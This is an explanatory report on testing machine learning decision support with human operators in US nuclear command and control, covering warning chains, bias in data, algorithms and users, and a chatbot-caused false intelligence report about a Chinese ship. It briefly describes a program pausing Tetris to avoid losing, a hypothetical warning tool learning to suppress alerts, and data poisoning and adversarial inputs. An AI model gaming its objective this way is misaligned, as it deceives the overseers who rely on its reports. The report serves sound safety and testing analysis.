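# Human-in-the-loop testing of machine learning decision support in nuclear command and control

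## Nuclear command and the place of machine learning in it

In human-in-the-loop testing, representative users work with a system so that testers can assess the person and the software together. In nuclear command, the software is decision support, meaning programs that sort, assess or recommend but leave the decision to a person. Developers increasingly build these programs with machine learning, so the programs derive their rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a tool might label a patch of heat on a satellite image as a probable rocket for a missile-warning crew, or rank possible responses for a general. The user's next action matters as much as the tool's output, and testers cannot observe it by testing the software alone.

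Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, networks and facilities through which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. Operators work its systems directly, while end users act on what the systems produce and may never touch them. The President of the United States, for example, is the most important end user of American warning software but will probably never look at its screen. Governments disclose little about NC3. Most public material is American, and almost none of it describes tests on nuclear systems in service, so evidence about how people and software perform together has to come largely from other military settings and from civilian work.

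### From a warning to an order

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the American system would respond to an imagined Russian first strike. An intercontinental missile leaves perhaps 15 to 30 minutes of warning, while a submarine-launched or regional missile may leave only a few.

The first indication of a missile launch would probably come from the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhaust. Warning crews check the detection and look for a second, independent kind of evidence, normally from large ground radars such as the one at Clear Space Force Station in Alaska. The military calls this requirement dual phenomenology. Sunlight can cause false detections by satellites, and debris can do the same with radar, but both systems are unlikely to make the same error at the same time. Confirmation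 takes longer because the radar can't detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon.

If the signs remain credible, officers convene a series of conferences over secure lines. In the first, they assess the warning data. In 1979, when a training tape at the North American Aerospace Defense Command made it look as if the Soviet Union was attacking, officers held only this first conference. If the evidence grows stronger, they hold a missile attack conference to confirm the details of the launch and review possible responses. These calls connect the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the staff of the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. Everyone follows a script, which saves time and leaves a record.

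Only the President can order a nuclear strike. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase that holds war plans and communications equipment, and the President proves his identity with codes from a card. He chooses from plans that Strategic Command prepared in advance or options that its planners adapt to the crisis. The command center and Strategic Command then turn the choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and transmit it by satellite, radio and aircraft. Crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers authenticate the message before they act on it, and a two-person rule stops any of them from acting alone.

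The January 2025 Breaking Defense article *ChatNC3* described military operations centres where staff officers type in data by hand or relay it over secure telephones, and a presidential order that passes down the hierarchy by voice. At each handover, somebody condenses the information. Satellite data become a detection, the detection becomes an assessment, and the assessment becomes a few sentences in a conference. A person near the end of the chain has little chance to check the raw data, and later summaries can repeat an early error as if it were a finding.

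### Where machine learning could help, and what is already there

Parts of the nuclear command chain have been automated from the start. In the 1950s the SAGE air defence network used large computers to process radar data, and by the 1970s American warning satellites relied on automatic recognition of infrared signatures to separate missile plumes from background clutter. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), a survey for the European Leadership Network think tank, describes the AI already inside NC3 as rule-based, a type that does well when inputs are predictable. Washington and Moscow both learned that automated warning was prone to false alarms and kept people in place to check it.

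Machine learning could be used at several points in nuclear command, starting with sorting sensor data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, gives the example of software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. It estimates from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether the object is a missile, so that it can filter out false tracks before they distract a crew. Similar software could compare a suspicious heat signature with those of known launches, or flag readings that suggest a faulty sensor.

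Data fusion means combining satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one picture. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for software that would do this and find connections that analysts might miss. Hays sees a difficulty in the large numbers of new satellites the Pentagon is adding, whose data are of mixed quality and which lack the nuclear certification of the older warning satellites. A fusion tool has to weight each source, and the crew reading the result may be unable to tell what weights it used.

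Agahi also distinguishes detecting a launch from judging whether it is a genuine threat. That judgment depends on political and military context that sensor data do not contain. The distinction matters for any test of such tools because a tool could be excellent at detection and still give its users almost no information about intent.

Further along the chain, officials want help with intelligence and planning. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) collects several of their proposals. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, wanted to receive intelligence products and information about the state of his own forces more quickly. If a president asked how to carry out a decision, Cotton wanted to offer options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. Hays imagines more ambitious software that would model how an adversary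 might react to each move and point out options that are not obvious.

Other proposals would use AI for tasks outside the decision itself. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command suggested that AI pick the fastest and most secure route for a message from the President to the forces, since no human operator could tell which of a hundred paths an enemy had compromised. The Air Force also wants a single AI interface to its Minuteman III maintenance data, which it now keeps in 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* (2026).

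Ambitions like these are easier to document than working systems. By Agahi's account, existing early-warning systems detect and track launches semi-automatically, and people interpret the results. TWZ reported that elsewhere in the Pentagon, AI already helps to monitor domestic airspace, process intelligence and manage logistics. US forces also used it for intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war against Iran. Less is documented about AI in nuclear command. Breaking Defense called nuclear command off-limits to AI at the start of 2025. A year later, Hays wrote that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3, although Strategic Command had begun to explore its uses. In June, Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) judged that nuclear applications were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon,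 with some work under way in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), published in September, says AI is already moving into intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, but names no system.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nuclear command draws on intelligence and communications that also serve conventional forces, so AI output can reach a nuclear conference without anyone deciding to put it there. None of the accounts identifies a machine learning tool in use between the American warning sensors and the President, but the military classifies so much that this doesn't show none exists.

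Outsiders know even less about other countries. In 2023, Saltini found unofficial Russian sources that described AI as already in use to guard patrol routes and support day-to-day decisions, and Chinese analysts who considered the technology too immature to support nuclear decisions.

### Classifiers, language models and agents

Officials tend to say "AI" for all of this, and the word covers software that fails in quite different ways.

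A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as missile or not a missile, or working sensor or faulty sensor. Because the correct category is in principle knowable, testers can feed the classifier recorded or simulated events and count its correct and incorrect answers. The hit rate is the share of real threats it reports as threats, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events it reports as threats. If designers lower the threshold for an alert, both rates tend to rise. A test with users then has to establish what a crew does with the alerts, including the wrong ones.

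A large language model is trained on a very large amount of text and writes by repeatedly predicting what should come next. When an analyst asks it to summarise forty intelligence reports, it does not choose from a fixed list of answers, and two different summaries may both be acceptable, so a tester learns little from counting correct answers. The tester has to compare each summary with its sources, looking for invented claims, omissions and shifts of emphasis, and then repeat the test with small changes to the wording of the request, because the output can vary. Omissions are also hard for a commander to catch, because a missing sentence, unlike a strange one, gives the commander no reason to query it.

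An agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching databases or running other programs, and chooses each step based on the results so far. A tester who reads only the final report will miss most of what can go wrong. For example, an agent compiling response options could query an out-of-date database at its third step and build a persuasive briefing on the result. Testers therefore need to run the agent in a realistic copy of the network, record every action and examine the whole sequence. They also need to establish whether the agent stays within its permissions and whether an operator can notice a problem and stop the agent in time.

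A single product can combine these. For example, a classifier might label a track "probable missile", and a language model might then write a paragraph describing the missile as confirmed. Both components could do well in separate tests that miss this change.

### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

In policy, the human in the loop is a person who authorises a decision. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, then the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for nuclear matters, used the phrase this way at a 2025 symposium when he promised that the President would always be the human deciding on nuclear use. Some officers also speak of a human "on the loop", who supervises a process and can intervene but does not approve every step.

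Machine learning engineers often use "human in the loop" to mean a person who helps make the software, such as an analyst who labels thousands of radar tracks as missile or debris so that a classifier can learn from them.

The human in "human-in-the-loop testing" is the tool's user. A member of a warning crew works through a simulated shift with the tool while testers record what the person and the software do. A government could keep its promise about the President and train its classifier on labels from the country's best analysts without ever watching a crew use the tool, so neither step is a substitute for this testing.

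### What a policy of human control settles

Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 is a statement of US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The wording that Hays quotes covers the functionality of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision, meaning that a nuclear order should take effect only if people deliberately carry it out. Cotton went a little further in testimony to the Senate in March 2025, in which he also covered the preparation of advice. He promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing the President's decisions as well as executing them.

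Other nuclear states have made promises of varying clarity. According to Saltini, Britain has committed itself to human control of its nuclear weapons and France to human oversight of critical decisions. When she wrote, China had taken no direct official position on AI in nuclear weapons systems, and Russia's position was even less clear. She also questioned how far the five governments in her survey meant the same thing by a human in the loop. The survey did not cover India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Even so, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that governments have found it easy to disavow a machine that launches on its own but have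 not yet formally committed to renouncing one. On 4 December 2026, the 75 states that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons issued a declaration calling on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference.

Even if every government keeps its pledge to leave decisions about nuclear use to people, those people could act on false information. Suppose a satellite detects heat and a classifier mislabels it as a missile. A fusion tool raises its confidence because a second source reports the same thing, although that source relies on the same satellite. A language model drafts the assessment that an officer reads out in the conference. The President listens, consults his advisers and orders a strike with his own codes.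 Crews carry out the order by hand, so people have taken every action that the policy reserves for them.

Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in a speech at an Arms Control Association event that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", more than from any direct authority over weapons (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative likewise asks what meaningful human control amounts to once decision-makers rely on AI-produced assessments. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence should cast doubt on it, adds to this concern.

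Neuman gave an official's reply on the same 2025 panel as Gebara, arguing that AI is only as good as the data it receives and that the software offers no way of telling whether those data are corrupt, so a person must be there to make sure the information is right. This gives the human a job beyond authorising, but it assumes that people can recognise bad data under pressure, which a policy cannot establish. Testers could measure this by giving crews a tool with corrupted inputs and a time limit, then counting how often they notice the corruption.

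### Testing, evaluation and the assurance case

Testing means running a system under chosen conditions and recording what happens. Evaluation means judging from that record whether the performance is good enough for the purpose. For example, a test might show that crews using a new tool recognise 47 of 50 simulated launches. Evaluators then judge whether 47 is enough for a warning system used at the end of a night shift against an enemy with decoys. They need a standard for that judgement, and it should be set before the trial begins.

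An assurance case connects both to a decision about use. It consists of a claim that a system is acceptable, the evidence for it, and the argument that links them. The claim might be that a tool helps warning crews discard false tracks without making them slower to recognise real ones. The evidence might be trials in which crews worked with and without the tool. The argument must then include reasons to believe that the trial crews resemble crews on duty, that the simulated launches resemble real ones, and that the version tested is the one now running. The format does not guarantee that any of this is true, but it lets critics see which assumptions the claim depends on.

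NC3 already has a formal process called certification. Hays describes it as a rigorous check that a system will perform exactly as intended, without bringing ambiguity or error into the chain of command, even under attack. The infrared warning satellites are certified. The directives that govern certification are classified, so outsiders cannot tell what part, if any, representative users play in it. Hays adds that the process suits closed, end-to-end systems, and that the military is fielding satellite networks that may feed into NC3 faster than anyone is working out how to certify them. He leaves open how to assure nuclear surety, the military's term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, when machine learning helps with data fusion or decision support. The requirement to perform exactly as intended is hard to apply to such software because its designers supply examples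 instead of rules.

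## How errors enter through data, algorithms and users

Errors in machine learning software may come from the examples it learns from, the way developers set up the learning, or what people do with the results. Johnathan Falcone's *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (2019) divides the sources of error in nuclear command in much the same way, into data, algorithms and the individual user. Falcone, a US Navy lieutenant, wrote it as a master's thesis for commanders who might have to adopt such software. He ran no trials and worked from open literature on machine learning, psychology and wargames. He wanted the military to adopt the software, but because bias could enter through both data and algorithms, he argued that end users, rather than developers, should stress test it and run scenarios on it to find out where it goes wrong. This is an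 early statement, for nuclear command, of the idea behind human-in-the-loop testing.

### Data

Data bias is systematic error that comes from what the training or input data contain, omit or mislabel. The biggest omission in missile warning data is a nuclear missile attack, which no crew has ever recorded, so developers have to train classifiers on missile tests, space launches and simulations.

Simulated training data can introduce an error that is easy to miss. Suppose the harmless examples are real satellite recordings, with the noise and dropouts of a working sensor, while the attack examples come from a simulator and look cleaner. The classifier can then separate the two groups by these sensor flaws alone, and it does almost perfectly on a test set from the same simulator. It would classify a real attack as harmless, because the recording would come from a real sensor and have the same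 flaws.

A lopsided mix of examples causes a different failure. Suppose 90 percent of the simulated launches are Russian, because analysts know most about Russian missiles, and the classifier recognises 98 percent of those but only 60 percent of the rest. Its overall hit rate is about 94 percent. A buyer who sees only that figure will not know that the tool misses four in ten launches from other countries.

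Mislabelled events are even harder to find, because the test data often contain the same mistake. If analysts label a series of missile tests as space launches because both go up from the same site, the classifier learns to treat launches from that site as harmless. When it later classifies a missile from that site as a space launch during testing, its answer matches the wrong label and the tester marks it correct.

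Tools that rank options for a commander need examples of decisions, and there are hardly any real ones. Falcone expected developers to turn to wargames, but saw three problems with them. First, players may not decide as they would in life, since a game can't reproduce the moral weight of using a nuclear weapon. Second, the red team, the players who stand in for the enemy, may have a poor idea of how Chinese or Russian leaders think. Third, the red team may not be allowed to act on what it does know. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American wargame about a conflict in the Middle East, Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper's red team devastated the US force with unconventional tactics. The organisers then reset the game and scripted most of the second round so that the American side would win, so a model trained on that round would have learned to predict that the enemy loses.

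Falcone also worried that presidents, as far as the public record shows, have not taken part in strategic wargames, so somebody else plays the President. He cites the political scientist Reid Pauly's analysis of 26 games, in which players used nuclear weapons twice. Cold War presidents never did, and Falcone concludes that wargame data may have an "upward" bias, towards nuclear use. This inference is weaker than his others because strategic wargames tend to start from severe crises that presidents have seldom faced. Their record of never using nuclear weapons is therefore little evidence of what a president would do in the players' position. Falcone may well be right about the direction of the bias, but there are no comparable real cases to check it against. His practical advice holds either way. He recommends that the owners of such a system discuss the likely direction of bias in the data,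 and plan for it, before anyone uses the system.

Good training doesn't help if the inputs are out of date. During the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike hit a school. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency information that nobody had updated to show the school. That was conventional targeting, but a warning tool that compares launches with a list of known test sites could fail in the same way if the list were two years old.

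An enemy can also corrupt the data. Falcone describes data poisoning, in which an attacker adds false examples to the training set, and "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to fool a trained model. In one experiment he cites, an image classifier labelled a picture of static as a lion with 99.99 percent confidence. The equivalent in missile warning would be a false track that the software identifies as an attack, though a person would see nothing significant in it.

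### Algorithms

Algorithmic bias is systematic error that comes from the model's design, objective or decision threshold. It can appear even when the data are sound.

The objective is the quantity that training is meant to maximise. Accuracy alone is a poor objective when attacks are rare. If one event in a million is an attack, a classifier that never raises an alarm is 99.9999 percent accurate but useless, and training only for accuracy pushes a model towards that behaviour.

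Falcone's example is a planning tool designed to maximise "second-strike capability", the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. One team of engineers might translate this into destroying military sites, and another into threatening cities. Both would meet the specification, but a president who wanted one approach could receive options designed for the other. Designers must also choose the tool's inputs, for example by deciding whether to count every Chinese missile submarine that satellites have not photographed in port. Counting boats that can't yet fire nuclear missiles overstates the threat, but leaving them out understates it if China finishes them sooner than expected. Either error would come from a designer's intelligence judgement rather than a bug in the code, and the commander may never hear about that judgement.

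A model can also learn to meet its objective in ways its designers did not intend. Falcone mentions a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. A warning tool trained to reduce false alarms could similarly learn to stop issuing warnings for the regions that produce the most false alarms.

The threshold matters as much as the objective. Suppose a classifier estimates a probability *p* that a track is a missile. Call the cost of a false alarm *F* and the cost of a missed attack *M*. The expected cost of raising an alert is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected cost of staying silent is *p* × *M*. An alert is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

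*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing an attack and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the tool should alert when the estimated probability of an attack is above 50 percent. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it should alert above 1 percent. Any fixed threshold therefore implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors, whether or not anybody has discussed it. An engineer who leaves the threshold at 50 percent has in effect decided that missing a nuclear attack is as bad as reporting one that isn't happening. Governments could reasonably disagree about the right ratio, because one with missile submarines safely at sea loses less from a late warning than one that keeps all its missiles in silos.

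An officer can take a model's confidence score at face value only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the tracks that score 90 percent turn out to be missiles. Neural networks often produce scores that are too high, and they can do so even on inputs very unlike their training data. Testers can check a spam filter's calibration against millions of real messages, but for nuclear attacks they have only simulations, so an officer who sees "98 percent" on a screen has no good way of knowing whether it should be 60.

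### Users

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the user acts on a wrong output. For example, the screen reads "missile, 98 percent" and an officer reports a launch without waiting for the radar. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. For example, the classifier misses a launch, and the crew takes the quiet screen as proof that nothing has happened and doesn't check the raw sensor data. Falcone drew on aviation research by the psychologist Linda Skitka, in which automation bias seemed to contribute especially to errors of omission. He thought stress and lack of time would probably make the bias worse in a crisis.

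People also reject good advice. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when the alternative was a human forecaster who did worse. They called this algorithm aversion. These findings come from outside nuclear command. For warning crews, Falcone offers only an anecdote that watch standers examine each track less closely when a system keeps reporting false ones.

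Crews are sometimes right to reject the machine's output. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American missile with "high reliability". The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, refused to believe the report, and no missile was coming. A tester therefore needs to know whether a crew overrules its software when the software is wrong, and learns little from how often the crew overrules it overall.

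Falcone does not discuss selective trust, in which users accept the outputs that fit their expectations and question the rest. A crew that has spent the week reading intelligence about a coming attack may accept an alarm that it would have questioned a month earlier. The crew's average rate of agreement with the tool can hide this, because it could look sensible even if the crew believed too many alarms during a crisis and too few in quiet months.

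Users also differ from one another. Falcone reports that younger participants in 2017 workshops held by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, seemed more comfortable with the idea of AI influencing a decision about nuclear war. If that is true of officers too, a trial with young crews may be a poor guide to how the generals who will read their reports would respond to AI. Users also change over time. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the State Department, identifies two more human problems, unskilled use and the gradual loss of skills. A crew that has let software sort its tracks for two years may no longer be able to sort them by eye, which would leave it with nothing to check the software against.

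### How the errors compound

Suppose the developers of a warning tool set a low alert threshold because they worry about missing an attack, and the resulting false-alarm rate is half a percent. If the sensors pick up 20,000 harmless heat events a year, the crew will see 100 false alarms, or about two a week, and probably no real attacks. After a year, every alert they have seen will have been wrong, and few people would treat the next one as an emergency. The low threshold has therefore made a missed attack more likely, even though the model is working as designed.

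The crew's errors can also enter the training data. If developers retrain the model on the crew's verdicts, a real missile test that a bored crew dismissed is labelled as a harmless event. The next version will be a little worse at recognising that kind of missile, so the crew will see fewer alerts that might lead them to correct the mistake.

McDonnell and colleagues add that several AI systems working together may interact in unpredictable ways, whereas Falcone mostly considers one tool and its user.

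*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) examines AI advice on whether to go to war. It argues that the usual focus on developers and users neglects integrators, the people who fit the software into an existing organisation. An integrator might decide, for example, whether a warning officer sees a score, a label or a coloured light. The officer might question a score of 62 percent but not a red light that represents the same score. Müller and colleagues say people tend to blame failures on either a design fault or a user error, and a poorly chosen display fits neither description.

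They also point out that bad advice about using force is almost impossible to prove wrong afterwards. If a government strikes first because software classified an enemy's troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody will know whether the troops would have attacked. Developers would therefore get hardly any feedback for retraining the software, and users would have little chance to learn when to trust it.

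Testing the model alone can reveal some data and algorithm errors, provided that the testers have independent data, but it can't reveal the user's errors. Suppose a classifier flags 95 of 100 simulated launches. One crew accepts all 95 alerts, keeps checking the raw data and catches four of the five launches the classifier missed, so it reports 99. A second crew accepts the alerts but assumes that no alert means no launch, so it reports 95. A third crew, tired of false alarms, dismisses 15 of the alerts and doesn't check the raw data, so it reports 80. The model scores 95 in all three cases. Simulating more launches would measure the model's detection rate more precisely but wouldn't show whether the crew will report 99 or 80. To find out whether the data, the algorithm or the user caused a given failure, testers need scenarios designed to separate the three.

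### The report about a Chinese ship

In a recent American case, an error passed from software through a series of people. The software helped with ordinary intelligence reporting and was not part of a nuclear command system. The case has a nuclear element only because of what a ship was supposed to be carrying.

According to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), a CNN article published in September, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and the military began planning to intercept the ship. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarizes the rest of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command had put intelligence about the ship's cargo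 manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also had AI write up this result in the usual format for intelligence reports, then sent the report out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely, found the error and called off the operation.

The analyst had the first chance to catch the mistake, and might have done so by asking which line of the manifest or which intercepted message supported the answer. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says only that the analyst did not detect the error, so it is unclear whether the analyst checked the answer at all.

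Writing the report was a second chance to catch the error, but using AI to write it made the error harder to notice. A person reading a chat window can see that the words came from a chatbot. A standard intelligence report has a familiar layout and tone, and military decision-makers are used to trusting such reports because an analyst has normally weighed the sources before writing one. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product. The second use of AI could therefore do harm without adding any new falsehood. A line stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have given readers a reason to ask questions, but officials seem to have discovered the chatbot's role only when they went back over the report.

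The commanders who received the report could have asked for the underlying evidence before sending up aircraft, but The Maritime Executive says they treated the report as accurate. The mix of sources may have helped persuade them, although this is a guess. When open-source information and signals intelligence agree, they normally corroborate each other, much as a satellite and a radar do in missile warning. In this case, a single chatbot had combined them and drawn the conclusion.

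The last check worked, but the accounts don't explain what prompted it. It also depended on officials having time to re-read a report while a boarding party got ready. They had that time because a cargo ship is slow, but a missile warning would leave little time for re-reading.

The evidence is thin in places. It comes from four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, and later coverage repeats their account. The Pentagon did not comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to tell how much of the error came from the data and how much from the algorithm. The manifest may have been ambiguous, or the chatbot may have hallucinated, producing a plausible claim with nothing behind it. Three Democratic senators who asked for an investigation wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination", according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They attributed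 the report to Special Operations Command Pacific, but ynet reported that this command supplied the information and that the analyst worked for Special Operations Command.

CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before. Schuler notes that different military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. That leaves verification to whoever reads the output. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays remarks that Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI center, made to the Los Angeles Times. He said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, but he also described targeting as a career field that had withered for two decades, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

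### Falcone's remedies

The first of Falcone's three proposals was a military liaison unit in Silicon Valley, led by a three-star general or admiral and modelled on Denmark's technology ambassador there. He thought the best machine learning developers worked outside the traditional defence industry and that many were reluctant to work with the Pentagon. The second was agile development, in which developers deliver software in short rounds and users help guide each one. This proposal included his call for users to stress test the equipment.

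The third was diversity, among developers as well as in command centres. He argued that if everyone on a team approaches a problem the same way, their biases add up instead of cancelling out. This is plausible, but he cites no evidence that mixed crews catch more software errors than uniform ones. Giving both kinds of crew the same faulty tool would be a fairly easy way to test this.

Unlike a liaison office in California, user testing might have helped in the case of the Chinese ship, but only if the testers had defined users broadly. An analyst trying out a chatbot at a desk can find that it sometimes misreads a manifest. To find out that a misreading can lead to aircraft being launched, testers would have to plant a false answer, let the analyst write it up, and pass the result to officers who do not know where it came from.

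## Where operators take part in testing, from requirements to service

The United States already tests whether its nuclear crews can carry out an order, and it expresses the result as a probability. The rules are in SI 526-01, a US Strategic Command instruction from June 2020. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act, and its director, Peter Hayes, described the contents in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026).

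Strategic Command asks for the reliability of "command and control procedures", which is the chance that a crew receives a valid emergency action message and completes every step needed to commit a weapon within the time limit. The time is measured from when headquarters transmits the message to when the crew releases the weapon. In between, the crew has to decode the message, check that it is genuine and operate the permissive action link, a coded lock on the weapon.

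The armed services collect the data in several ways. If feasible, a missile's test flight begins with an exercise message, so that the crew goes through the full sequence before launch. Otherwise, testers can break the mission into phases and score each one separately. Twice a year, the Air Force holds Simulated Electronic Launch Minuteman tests, in which crews follow the launch procedure and turn the keys, but stop just short of firing the missile. The services can supplement these results with data from realistic training exercises, provided that they identify the source.

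Strategic Command does not combine the crew's score with the weapon's. Its planners estimate the probability that a weapon will arrive at its target like this:

probability of arrival = PLS × WSR × PTP × (1 − PCLIP)

PLS is the probability that the weapon survives until launch, WSR is the reliability of the weapon system, PTP is the probability that it penetrates enemy defences, and PCLIP is the probability that it hits terrain on the way. The formula leaves out the crew's reliability, and Strategic Command collects data on it only to spot deficiencies and trends. Hayes uses invented figures to show why this omission matters. If the weapon works 90 percent of the time, and the crew receives and acts on a valid order 85 percent of the time, the probability that both go right is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, rather than the 0.90 that planners would use if they looked only at the weapon.

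The multiplication assumes that crew and hardware failures are independent, which may not be true under attack, but there is a gap whatever the exact number. Hayes argues that such figures could give commanders false confidence and make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. The point about presidents is speculative, because outsiders don't know whether presidents ever see these figures.

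The clock's late start matters more for decision support. By the time headquarters transmits the message, the warning crew has reported, the conferences are over and the President has chosen. A missile crew does well on this test by following a valid order quickly. A warning crew may need to do almost the reverse and disbelieve its own screen, as Petrov did in 1983, so a good score at one job is little evidence of skill at the other. SI 526-01 is about weapons, so it doesn't show whether warning crews are tested, and the rules for them may be classified. Hayes also thinks its measures suit older equipment run by people. He would add the false-positive rates of AI software, its resistance to hostile inputs, and the timing of exchanges between people and AI.

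### Official guidance for machine learning tools

The main American guidance on testing machine learning comes from the Department of Defense and covers the military in general. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational testing, in which typical users work with a system in realistic conditions to see whether it serves its mission. It applies to the combatant commands, which include Strategic Command, and to secret "special access" programmes. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on developmental testing, which is done during design to find faults and check specifications.

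The guidebook also covers the test frameworks of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office. The frameworks have four focus areas. The guidebook recommends actions for human-systems integration, which means fitting a system to its users.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The guidebook also leaves the testing of generative AI to later releases. The guidance therefore clearly covers a classifier that sorts missile tracks, but not a chatbot like the one that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. Chatbots are much easier to bring into a headquarters than a new warning system.

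In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) criticise testing for focusing on the performance and reliability of the technical artefact and neglecting how it works with operators. Both Pentagon documents direct testers to look at operators, so the criticism probably applies more to practice than to the written rules.

### Before there is a finished tool

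No public document describes operators testing a machine learning tool for nuclear warning, but the general guidance suggests what they would do. Suppose a tool labels each heat track for a warning crew as a missile, a space launch or harmless.

Operators can contribute before anyone writes software. Engineers watch a shift, show the crew a sketch of the proposed tool and ask them to talk through recorded events, including past false alarms. The crew explains what it does with an ambiguous track, whom it calls and how long it can wait. Testers turn this into a list of tasks and a list of unacceptable errors, with a limit for each. The manual calls for a similar analysis of what the system, "including the human", is meant to do and what might prevent it. According to the guidebook, testers should make sure that requirements are testable. For example, they could replace "The tool should help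 the crew", which is not testable, with "Crews with the tool should report at least as many simulated launches within 60 seconds as crews without it".

End users will probably name errors that the crew would not think of. Suppose the tool labels a track a missile and changes the label to "space launch" 40 seconds later. The crew may consider this a nuisance, since the screen now shows the right answer. The error is much more serious for an officer who has just told a conference about a missile. Senior officials, rather than the crew or the officer, should decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed attack, because that is a question of policy. They should put their decision in writing before engineers set the threshold.

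Operators then check the examples from which the tool will learn. Two crew members might each label the same 300 tracks without seeing the existing labels or each other's. If they disagree, someone checks the original sources. The results go into a data card, a document that records where a dataset came from and how people labelled it. Testers also need to know which disputes can't be resolved, because they can't fairly mark the tool wrong on a track that experienced crews can't classify.

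The manual also requires an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. It should represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include some examples unlike those in training. This rule is sensible, but datasets with no examples in common can still share their labellers' mistakes, so different people should label the independent set, preferably using different sources.

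Once engineers have a prototype, operators spend an hour or two using it on recorded or simulated tracks and say aloud what they think the screen means. They may read a grey icon as "harmless" when the designer meant "no data". The session produces a recording, the operators' comments and a list of design changes. Because the tool is about to change, the session is poor evidence that the finished version will be safe. However, a misleading icon is much cheaper to fix at this stage than after delivery.

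The Air Force has run bigger prototype trials outside nuclear command in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, six industry teams and one in-house team took part in the second sprint at a battle lab near Las Vegas, where they had to match aircraft and other platforms, and their weapons, to targets. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force found the sprint eye-opening but said it also showed the limits of AI.

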